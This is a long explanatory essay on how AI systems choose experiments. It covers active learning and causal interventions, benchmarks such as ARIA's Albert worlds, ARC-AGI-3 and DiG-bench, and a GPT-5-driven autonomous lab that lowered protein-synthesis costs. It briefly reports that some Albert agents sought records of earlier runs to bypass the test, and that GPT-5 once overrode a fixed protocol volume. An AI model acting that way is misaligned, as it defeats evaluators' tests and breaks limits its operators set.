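Suppose one of the chemists' reagents breaks down above a certain temperature, and they want to find that threshold. Call the bottom of the possible range 0 and the top 1. Each test shows only whether the reagent broke down at the temperature they tried.

They need about 1,000 evenly spaced tests to locate the threshold to within 0.001 if they plan every test in advance, but only 10 if they use each result to choose the next test. They start at 0.5. If the reagent survives, the threshold must be higher, so they try 0.75, and if it breaks down there, they try 0.625. Each test halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after 10 tests it is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 wide.

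This is *active learning*, in which the learner chooses which data point to obtain next. For a precision of ε, the advance plan takes about 1/ε tests and the active learner about log₂(1/ε), so the gap widens as the chemists ask for more precision. For a precision of one millionth, the advance plan takes about a million tests and the active learner about 20.

Choosing each test still saves work when some results are wrong. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the temperature, it provides at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. The chemists then need about 19 tests or somewhat more, which is still far fewer than 1,000.

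In other problems, choosing saves only a constant factor. Suppose the reaction works only inside a window 0.001 wide, somewhere between 0 and 1. A failed test rules out one small spot and gives no hint about where to look next. A program that stops when it finds the window will need about 500 tests on average, half of the 1,000 needed to test every spot.

If yield rises in a straight line with temperature, the chemists can best estimate the slope by running half the tests at each end of the temperature range. This takes a third as many tests as even spacing would for the same precision. They can plan these tests in advance, so a closed loop would add nothing. If they are repeating one measurement to average out its error, they have no choice of tests to make.

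Matti Kääriäinen, a computer scientist, proved a more general limit in 2006. If even the best rule available to the learner gets a fixed share of cases wrong, then in the worst case active learning reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor, whatever the target accuracy. Choosing one's own data therefore helps most when one result rules out many possibilities at once. It's hard to know in advance whether a real scientific problem is like that.

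### Telling cause from correlation

A learner can't answer some questions by watching, no matter how long it watches. Suppose the chemists' file records whether the chemist dried the solvent before each reaction (X = 1 if so) and whether the yield was good (Y = 1 if so). Out of 100 records, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a dried solvent, and 10 have only a good yield.

Drying the solvent (X) may lead to a high yield (Y). Or careful chemists may both dry their solvents and weigh their reagents accurately, with only the weighing affecting the yield. If X and Y each independently match the chemist's carefulness about 89% of the time, they will match each other about 80% of the time, because 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.8. Both explanations then predict the same records: 40% with both X and Y, 40% with neither, and 20% with only one. Even a billion such records would not favour either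 explanation.

An *intervention*, which means setting a variable on purpose and watching what changes, can separate them. The chemists dry the solvent in every run, whoever is working that day. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal inference, do(X = 1) means that someone has set X to 1:

- If drying improves the yield, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8.
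- If carefulness drives both, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

In the old records, the yield was good in 80% of the reactions with dried solvent under either explanation.

One experiment with repeated runs is enough. In 20 runs, the chemists should expect about 16 good yields if drying works and about 10 if it doesn't. Getting 16 would favour the hypothesis that drying works by about 47 to 1.

Passive data can do better when it covers more variables. If the file also recorded how accurately each chemist weighed the reagents, the team could compare equally accurate chemists who did and did not dry their solvents. Astronomers have learned a great deal about what moves the planets through observation alone. But the team can't be sure it has recorded every hidden cause that matters, whereas setting X at random breaks its link with all of them.

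In two papers from 2005 and 2006, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments it takes to identify a system's *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. For N variables (with N greater than 2), N − 1 experiments are enough if each one sets a single variable. If each experiment can set any number of variables at once, independently of one another, log₂ N + 1 are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. With 64 variables, 63 experiments are enough in the first case and 7 in the second.

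The seven-round design gives each variable a different six-digit binary number. In the first experiment, the researcher sets every variable whose first digit is 1 to a random value, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the researcher sets one of them and leaves the other alone, which gives the direction of any arrow between them. In the seventh round, the researcher only observes, to find out which variables have arrows between them.

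These bounds assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, and enough runs of each experiment to measure the probabilities exactly. Hidden causes can raise the number of experiments needed. The researcher can also plan all seven rounds beforehand, so the job requires intervention but not a learner that reacts to its results.

### Picking the next experiment

When the best next experiment does depend on earlier results, a program needs a way to compare its options. Dennis Lindley, a statistician, proposed one in 1956. Let θ be the unknown that the program wants to learn. Its uncertainty about θ is the *entropy*

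H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

which statisticians measure in bits. If the threshold temperature could be in any of 1,024 equally likely places, H(θ) is 10 bits. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after seeing the result:

EIG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | result)]

A test in the middle of the range leaves 512 of the 1,024 places whatever the result, so it provides exactly 1 bit of information. A test a tenth of the way along usually leaves about nine-tenths of the places and provides 0.47 bits on average. Halving the interval is the best choice because it has the highest expected gain.

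The same formula applies to the solvent question. If the two explanations are initially equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Another old record provides 0 bits of information, while one run in which the chemists deliberately dry the solvent provides about 0.07 bits.

Expected information gain treats all knowledge about θ as equally valuable. If θ includes the yield of every possible recipe, a program that maximised the gain would spend many runs finding out exactly how bad the bad recipes are. Chemists who want a high yield would use *Bayesian optimization* instead. A statistical model predicts a yield μ for each untested recipe and attaches an uncertainty σ to it. The program then runs the recipe with the highest score, and one common choice of score is

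μ + κσ

where κ sets how much the program values uncertainty. With κ = 2, three recipes might compare like this:

| Recipe | Predicted yield μ (%) | Uncertainty σ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 1 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 8 | 86 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 60 |

The program runs B, which might turn out much better than predicted. Suppose B yields only 66%. The model now predicts about 66% for B with an uncertainty of, say, 2, so B's score drops to 70 and the program runs A next. Trying B is *exploring*, and running A because it looks best is *exploiting*. AlphaGo Zero's search balanced the two by adding a bonus to moves it had tried less often.

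If κ were 0, the program would run A every time and never find out about B. It would choose all its own data but learn almost nothing from it, which is an exception to Silver and Sutton's third premise. If κ were very large, it would waste runs on C.

Benjamin Shields and colleagues compared this method with human chemists in their 2021 paper *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as a Tool for Chemical Synthesis*. They built a game around a reaction with 1,728 possible combinations of ingredients and conditions, in which the player picks a few combinations at a time and sees the real yields. Fifty expert chemists and engineers played it, as did the software. The people made better first choices because they already knew chemistry, but the software overtook their average within about 15 experiments, and its results varied less.

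This was close to a matched comparison, and the software chose experiments better than typical experts did. It was not better at chemistry in general, because Shields and colleagues had decided which 1,728 combinations it could choose from.

### Whether the system has to do the choosing

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, made the best-known argument that systems which choose their own data will outperform those that don't. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responded to people who hoped to make AI safer by building only *tools*, which analyse data and give advice but take no actions. He argued that agents would be more useful because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. He also argued that they would be more intelligent, because the methods that teach a program to choose actions can also teach it which data to learn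 from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next, while a tool has only the data people give it.

The mathematics supports Gwern's claim when each result changes what the learner should do next. For example, 10 tests, each chosen using the earlier results, can locate a threshold at least as precisely as 1,000 evenly spaced tests. The advantage varies with the problem, and it disappears for estimating the slope of a line because people can plan the best tests in advance.

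People can also run the experiments and give the program the results. If a chemist dries the solvent on purpose and records what happens, the record separates the two explanations as well as if the program had ordered the run. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements that people had planned and paid for. A chemist could also find the threshold temperature in the same 10 tests by using each result to pick the next temperature. A program that chooses its own experiments improves on a good human experimenter only if it chooses faster or better. Shields and colleagues found that software can choose better among options people have listed. The Atari results suggest that a learner also benefits from data about its own mistakes, which a human experimenter might not think to collect.

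*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind, further challenges Gwern's argument. They tested whether an AI system could learn how to experiment without ever having run an experiment. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first intervened on a small system of linked variables to find out what affected what, and then used the answer to reach a goal. The agents took no actions during training. When later allowed to intervene on new systems, the agents discovered causal links that had never appeared in the training records and used them to reach their goals.

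A language model trained only to predict text could do something similar after seeing a few example experiments in its prompt, with the reasoning explained. This may be less surprising than it sounds, because people have written many descriptions of experiments and their results.

The agents in this study learned a strategy from passive data, but they still had to intervene to find out how each new system worked. So a developer could train a model entirely on a fixed dataset and sell it as a tool, and it could prove to be a competent experimenter once a customer connects it to a robot. The advantage Gwern describes would then come mostly from what people let the system do after training, rather than from how they trained it.

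## Tests in invented worlds with unknown rules

It is hard to use real science to test whether a model can experiment well, because the answer may already be in the model's training data. If the chemists' program reports that drying the solvent raises the yield, it may have learned this from its trials or from a textbook. To rule out prior knowledge, researchers invent worlds with their own rules. As long as those rules stay secret, a system can discover them only through its own trials.

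Models can know a lot of science and still experiment badly. According to the research institute Ai2, the best models of 2022 did well on multiple-choice science exams for schoolchildren but scored below 10% when they had to show the same knowledge by running experiments in ScienceWorld, a simple virtual environment. By early 2025 the top models scored in the low 80s. But ScienceWorld follows real school science, so what a model has read can still help it.

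### Albert and its five worlds

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, tested an AI system in worlds where textbook knowledge doesn't help. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the system, Albert, in which a language model plays five roles in a closed loop. An Explorer first tries out the instruments and records the results. A Theorist reads the record and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, each with an experiment to test it. A Director picks the most useful one, and a Technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. The Theorist then starts again with the new results. When the record is too long for the model to read at once, a Chronicler summarises the older part. The Director submits a theory when it judges the work complete, or after 24 hours at the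 latest.

Albert explored five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had three to six instruments and about five rules. The rules differed from those on Earth, so ordinary scientific intuition could mislead. ARIA has not published the rules, so that they don't end up in the training data of future models.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted the rules it found in its best run. These are the results for the two newest models, from OpenAI and Google:

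| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | all but one | all |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |
| Physics | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |
| Genetics | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |

If each world had exactly five rules, for a total of 25, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. The ecology, physics and genetics worlds each had rules that no model found.

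The scoring makes the systems look better than they are, partly because it uses only the best of three runs. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding each of five rules in any one run. It finds two rules in an average run, but the best of three runs finds about 2.9 on average. Someone who uses such a system on a real problem can't pick out the best run by counting correct rules, because the true rules aren't known.

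The scoring also didn't penalize false rules. A theory with three true rules and two false ones got the same score as a theory with only the three true ones, although a chemist who relied on the first theory would waste time on its false rules. But a partly correct rule earned nothing. Gemini and GPT models graded the theories, and people checked many of the results.

The engineers who built GPT-5.5 had never seen or looked for the rules of ARIA's chemistry world, so the model found out something they did not know. Testing whether it is better at this than they are would require giving them the same instruments and the same 24 hours, but the study reports no scores for people.

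Scores rose a good deal in the six months before the study. ARIA's project page, *AI in Science*, lists no newer results for Albert, so these figures exclude the stronger models OpenAI and Anthropic released over the summer.

Some agents in early runs also looked for records of previous attempts and tried to use them instead of running their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha point out that this is reasonable for a system told to solve a problem, since old records are evidence. But it would have ruined the test, so they isolated each run from the others.

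### Forty ingredients and a limited budget

Rowstron and Chadha also gave Albert an engineering problem called Alloy. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients, each in an amount from 0 to 1, into the best possible material. Testing every combination of just the two extreme amounts would take 2⁴⁰ experiments, or about a trillion. A perfect material was worth 100. The first 15 experiments didn't affect the score, but each one after that lowered it.

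Each experiment gave readings of conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and corrosion resistance, with random error. The final score depended on the submitted material's true quality. Suppose an agent tests 20 materials that are all worth 70, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 20 readings will be about 79 on average, and an agent that trusts it will submit a material worth 70. Measuring that material again would probably expose the mistake, but the agent would lose points for the extra measurement.

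The researchers tested two OpenAI models and two Gemini models, running each one 50 times in each of four configurations. In the simplest configuration, the model could only use the instruments. In the others, it could also write and run programs, keep notes on strategy from one run to the next, or do both. A filter removed exact recipes from the notes, so in later runs the model could learn from them to double-check good readings, but not which material had performed best.

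For comparison, Rowstron and Chadha built their own optimizer, called Static, with the help of a coding tool. This puts Albert against a tool made by its own makers, who understood the problem before they wrote any code. They chart Static's result beside those of the agents but don't conclude which did better, so the study doesn't support the claim that the agents beat their makers' tool. Even a clear win would have meant little more than beating a quick reference program, since Static was included as a sanity check.

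ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that the extra equipment gave "almost no automatic benefit".

Letting a model write code sometimes made its score worse, because some models used it to search on a much larger scale. The Gemini models often fitted statistical models to their readings and then ran compute-intensive optimizers, including forms of Bayesian optimization, over up to hundreds of thousands of possible mixtures. Many of these programs ran out of time or memory. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, and all but the first 15 counted against it. GPT-5.4 used about 35 with code, and about 22.5 when it also had notes from earlier runs.

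In one run, GPT-5.4 surveyed a few mixtures with its free experiments, found a promising region and tested four more candidates there. It then wrote a larger program, which timed out, so it cut the program down to two candidates. One of these small steps improved the material substantially, and the model submitted its answer after 21 experiments. It did better than the Gemini models because it chose a search that suited the budget, as a chemist must when every reaction costs money.

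### ARC-AGI-3

Unlike ARIA, ARC-AGI-3 has human scores for comparison. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests of general intelligence, released this set of games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has up to seven actions, with no explanation of what they do or how to win. A player scores higher by completing more levels and using fewer actions.

To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and a score of 100% means matching the baseline on every level. Because the baseline excludes people who failed to complete the level, the average person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human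 tester scored 48%.

AI scores rose quickly. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a different one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

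The two Astra scores come from different *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its history and carries out its actions. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its private reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarised long histories. Astra's scores varied with the harness and with how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed before each move:

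| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

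ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up to compare models fairly, as The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to use the Standard scores for such comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to what a system can learn by acting, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

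In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to master Go, whose rules it already had, while Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. So the number of trials a system needs may be less of an obstacle in a laboratory than AlphaGo Zero's training suggested, at least when each trial gives a clear answer.

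### DiG-bench

Some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 comes from seeing what is on the grid. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished all five in about as many steps as people took. Their own test, released in August, has 70 games in which the whole world is a short string of characters. The player knows neither the rules nor the goal of each level. Many games include a creative mode, where players can experiment without using up their limited steps.

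In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge by activating an object, but then meets a barrier three characters wide, which is too wide for the bridge. In creative mode, the player finds that standing on a "~" makes the bridge three times as long. The player restarts the level, carries the "~" to the barrier, builds the longer bridge and crosses.

The best model on the full set, Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games, and the weakest won one. To test what made the games hard, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of the rules and goal, but no advice on strategy. It won 69 games with the description and 18 when it had to find the rules itself. It also almost stopped using creative mode when it had the description. It could therefore plan and carry out a solution in nearly every game, and its main weakness was finding the rules.

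At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. In *Import AI 469*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, contrasts this with the 20% of games that the best models won in the hardest of the seven tiers. He guesses that AI will match people on DiG-bench by the middle of 2027. The human figure is a demanding standard because it pools the successes of many players, some from puzzle-solving communities. Pooled in the same way, the models in the basic harness won 57 of 70 games, including 9 of the 20 in the two hardest tiers.

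Battleday and colleagues also tried more elaborate harnesses on those two tiers. One of them, Prime Agent, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but on the two tiers it did no better than Opus 5 in the basic harness.

A harness that did help appeared in September, in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The model writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays every past action through the program and lists the wrong predictions, so the model can correct its theory. The model can then use the program to search for a plan without taking any actions in the game. While the model carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops the plan at the first mismatch.

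Stopping after a wrong prediction matters because a plan based on a wrong theory can waste many moves. In one ARC-AGI-3 level, the player has to refuel at stations that work only once. Without the check for wrong predictions, the model planned to reuse them, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at a station it had already emptied. On the ten hardest public games, removing the check cut Claude Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 52.4%, and writing the theory in prose instead of code cut it to 58.8%.

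With Schema, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, up from 58.7% in its usual coding harness. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public DiG-bench games in the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 without Schema and all 21 with it. Astra may therefore reach Clark's milestone well before 2027. But Zeng and colleagues did not test it on the 49 games that Battleday and colleagues keep private, which are a better test of whether it can handle rules it hasn't seen before.

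Code helped much more here than in the Alloy test, perhaps because the models used it differently. Schema's program has to reproduce everything that has happened so far, so a single wrong prediction exposes a mistake. In Alloy, every reading contained random error, so even a perfect theory would not have matched the record exactly. A laboratory version of Schema would need to determine whether each mismatch came from an error in the theory or from noise.

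### What invented worlds leave out

The instruments in these worlds always work as designed. Even Alloy's readings had only steady random noise, whereas a real thermometer can drift and a reagent can go bad halfway through a series of trials. A system that had never used a faulty instrument might revise a correct theory to fit the faulty readings. Rowstron and Chadha expect adaptive systems to be most useful where instruments and the goal change during the work, but they tested neither condition.

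The goals are also much clearer than in research. Alloy gave its agents a number to maximise. ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench conceal the goal, but the game moves on to the next level when the player reaches it. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. The ten chemists get no signal when they have understood a reaction, and they may have to decide halfway through that a cheaper solvent matters more than a higher yield.

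Finally, a person wrote or at least approved the rules of these worlds. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many practice environments that a new short game often resembles something the model has seen. In one of their games, a variation on an old family of logic puzzles, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Rowstron and Chadha worry that worlds built with a model's help may favour models. A rule written for a game is also short enough to state and possible to find, whereas the yield from an untried solvent may depend on dozens of small effects that no short rule describes.

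## An AI-run laboratory that beat a published result

Cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells, is a real-world problem in which many small effects interact. Laboratory staff break open *E. coli* bacteria and keep the liquid, called the *lysate*, which contains the cells' machinery for building proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, amino acids to build it from, *nucleotides* to build the RNA that carries the instructions, an energy source, salts, and a buffer to control acidity. Drug developers can test many proteins quickly this way, but the ingredients are expensive.

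In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, announced that they had found a recipe that cost less than the best published one. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 chose the mixtures to test, and Ginkgo's robots did most of the physical work. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the method in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

The recipe they beat came from a group led by Michael Jewett, a bioengineer now at Stanford University. The group's experience shows why intuition is a poor guide to choosing ingredients. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) started from a minimal mixture and tried adding ingredients one at a time. Buffer, glucose, ribose (a sugar) and phosphate each failed to raise the yield. Yet the final recipe contains all four and makes more than four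 times as much protein as the minimal mixture. Someone who dropped each ingredient after it failed on its own would never have found that recipe. Choosing which of 21 ingredients to include gives 2²¹ combinations, or about two million, even before deciding how much of each to use.

### One trip round the loop

GPT-5 began each cycle by designing the contents of a plastic plate with 384 small wells. It specified 78 mixtures, and the robots made each one four times, which filled 312 wells. The other wells held controls and known amounts of the protein, sfGFP. This engineered jellyfish protein glows green, so the brightness of a well shows how much protein is in it.

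GPT-5 chose from a list of available ingredients to fill 11 of the 20 microlitres in each well. The standard protocol reserved the rest for lysate (5 microlitres), DNA (2) and a basic buffer (2).

A program then tested whether the robots could carry out each design. It checked the layout, the controls, the number of repeats, and whether each ingredient was in stock and in a volume the machines could dispense. Some designs failed these checks, so the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed.

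In Boston, robotic arms and a track moved the plate between carts that each held one instrument. The machines dispensed the ingredients, kept the plate at 30 °C, usually for 20 hours, and measured its brightness. Software converted the readings into grams of protein per litre and sent them back to GPT-5.

GPT-5 analysed the results and wrote a laboratory notebook entry with its observations and new hypotheses. In one case, it noted that much of the cost came from NTPs, energy-rich nucleotides with three phosphate groups. It suggested supplying cheaper precursors, including ribose and NMPs (nucleotides with one phosphate group), so that the lysate could make NTPs from them. Ginkgo's staff bought many of the ingredients GPT-5 requested, which it could then use in later designs. GPT-5's part of a cycle took about an hour, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots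 hint at a new approach to biology*, while the reaction took 20 hours.

Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in only two of the plates they ran. On one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed buffer volume to fit in extra ingredients. On the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well, and no protein formed. The checking program had already rejected other faulty designs, so these two plates don't show how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

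### Six rounds

The team ran six rounds over six months and numbered them from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started with no experimental data | It made some protein |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the ingredients GPT-5 had requested | Lower cost, higher yield |
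| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet, analysis tools, Olsen's paper, more data, new DNA, better lysate | A jump in both |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring guide by human experts for choosing among designs | Similar cost per litre, higher yield |

In round 0, identical mixtures on the same plate often gave very different readings, which GPT-5 noted in its notebook entries. Ginkgo's staff found that some ingredients were too concentrated to dispense accurately and others were forming solids. They changed the stock solutions, which reduced the typical variation between repeats from over 40% on some plates to 17%.

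The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. Rounds 1 and 2 were both smaller than round 0, so they had fewer chances to find a cheaper mixture by luck. If GPT-5 had learned nothing and every mixture had had the same chance of being the cheapest, round 1 would have beaten round 0 about 18% of the time (1,656 / (1,656 + 7,502)). Round 2 would have beaten both earlier rounds about 28% of the time, and both improvements would have happened together about 5% of the time. So the results probably helped GPT-5 design better mixtures, although the improved stocks and new ingredients may explain some of the gain.

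The published counts don't agree. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, but their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) report 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues also give these larger figures, without explaining the difference. The extra 100 plates may have been used for tests outside the six rounds, but that is a guess. The count of 480 plates is safer because it matches the round-by-round figures.

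### Where the saving came from

The best mixture produced sfGFP for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram for Olsen and colleagues' recipe. These figures cover ingredients at laboratory prices, but not wages or equipment.

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes:

- Olsen and colleagues: $1,676 / 2.4 g = $698 per gram
- GPT-5 and Ginkgo: $1,283 / 3.04 g = $422 per gram

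The new mixture therefore costs about 23% less per litre and makes about 27% more protein (the older yield was 2.39 g/L before rounding). At the older yield, its protein would have cost about $535 per gram.

| Ingredient | Olsen and colleagues | Cheapest new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate (% of volume) | 30 | 25 |
| DNA (nM) | 8.7 | 5 |
| Ribose (mM) | 50 | 77.4 |
| Phosphate (mM) | 15 | 11.2 |
| Glucose (mM) | 10 | 6.9 |
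| AMP, an NMP (mM) | 3 | 0.6 |
| CMP and UMP, two other NMPs (mM each) | 2.15 | 0.4 |
| GMP, the fourth NMP (mM) | 2.15 | none (0.2 guanine instead) |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which make up over 90% of the older recipe's cost. The cost of everything else fell from about $143 to about $79 per litre, which accounts for only $64 of the $393 difference. The standard protocol, not GPT-5, fixed the amounts of lysate and DNA. GPT-5 helped find a mixture that made more protein despite having less of both.

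Olsen and colleagues aimed to get the cost of ingredients other than lysate and DNA below $100 per gram of protein, rather than to minimise the total cost, and stopped when they reached $60. The new recipe costs $26 on the same measure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, notes that the older group had reported $55 and $36 per gram. Those figures come from an early version of the older paper and also exclude lysate and DNA, so they aren't comparable with the $422 total.

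The record also depends on the container. These reactions need oxygen, and a small tube lets in more of it than a well in a plate does. The $422 figure comes from tubes that people filled by hand to retest the best mixtures. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made 0.29 grams per litre, or about $4,400 per gram. Another new recipe made 0.72 grams per litre in plates, compared with an estimated 0.25 for the older recipe, though the new recipe's results varied a lot.

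Olsen and colleagues also ran their recipe in a small reactor supplied with pure oxygen and got 3.7 grams per litre. At the same cost per litre, that would be about $453 per gram, not counting the oxygen or the reactor. Changing the container had already brought the older recipe close to the new record. The new recipe might also improve with more oxygen.

### How to divide the credit

People chose the problem, the goal and the limits on each experiment. According to Buntz's *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that GPT-5 then worked out the details of the experimental design. Human scientists also fixed the stock solutions, prepared the lysate and loaded the machines.

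Round 3 is the hardest to interpret. Just before it, Ginkgo's staff switched to a different piece of DNA and improved how they made the lysate. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer with analysis tools, more detailed data, and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Cost and yield both improved sharply, but the results don't show how much each change helped. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same point.

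According to Buntz, Jewett told *Nature* that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is hard to know how much his group's paper helped GPT-5. The ingredients support his view. One of the biggest differences in the cheapest recipe is that guanine and ribose replace GMP, and Olsen and colleagues had already found that this swap could work.

However, before it saw the paper, GPT-5 had proposed NMPs, ribose and potassium phosphate, which were all important to Olsen and colleagues' savings. This is the best evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry of its own. Some of the older recipes that Olsen and colleagues compared used NMPs, so GPT-5 may have learned about them from earlier publications, though picking out a promising idea from old papers is still a useful skill. GPT-5 also found that adenosine could replace some of the AMP, but the cheapest recipe doesn't use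 this substitution.

GPT-5's explanations of why the mixtures worked are less certain. In round 5, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap additive, made a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises RNA and the cell's protein-building machinery. But GPT-5 chose the amount of spermidine deliberately rather than at random, so it may have added spermidine more often to mixtures that were already good, and other ingredients could explain the difference. The cheapest recipe contains no spermidine. Smith and colleagues say GPT-5's explanations are plausible and need further tests.

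The equipment made a much larger search possible. Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work, using statistical designs, active-learning software and their own expertise. GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested about 24 times as many. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses, rather than to being smarter than scientists.

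This could be right, but the experiment can't confirm it, because Smith and colleagues report no trial in which human experts or a standard optimizer had the same robots, ingredients and number of plates. Bayesian optimization would have been an obvious comparison, since it had already overtaken the average expert in Shields and colleagues' reaction game. It might have found the same recipe with fewer plates, or done worse because it could not have tried ingredients missing from its list.

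Running Olsen and colleagues' recipe with Ginkgo's new DNA and lysate, in the new smaller amounts, would also have shown how much of the extra protein came from GPT-5's mixture. The published comparison instead compares Ginkgo's measurements with the other group's. Repeating round 3 without the rival paper would have shown how much the paper helped.

People, GPT-5 and robots together found a cheaper recipe, but the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-5 chose experiments better than a person or an ordinary optimizer would have.

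Kelly has since spent months planning a protein-design contest between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. It could help settle the question if both sides get the same equipment and number of trials.

### How well the result holds up

OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that experienced people still had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best recipes on twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a different test detected nine. Olsen and colleagues had tested their recipe on more than 20 proteins. Three laboratories also prepared that recipe with their own ingredients and lysate, and their yields differed by only about 9%.

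No other laboratory seems to have published a replication of the new recipe. Ginkgo Bioworks sells a version, the *CFPS Economy kit*, and advertises that it makes over 40% more protein per dollar than the company's standard kit. This is a seller's claim about its own products, so it doesn't confirm the comparison with Olsen and colleagues. Everyone who wrote the GPT-5 study has worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, and the two companies paid for it. The study had not gone through peer review as of June, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026).

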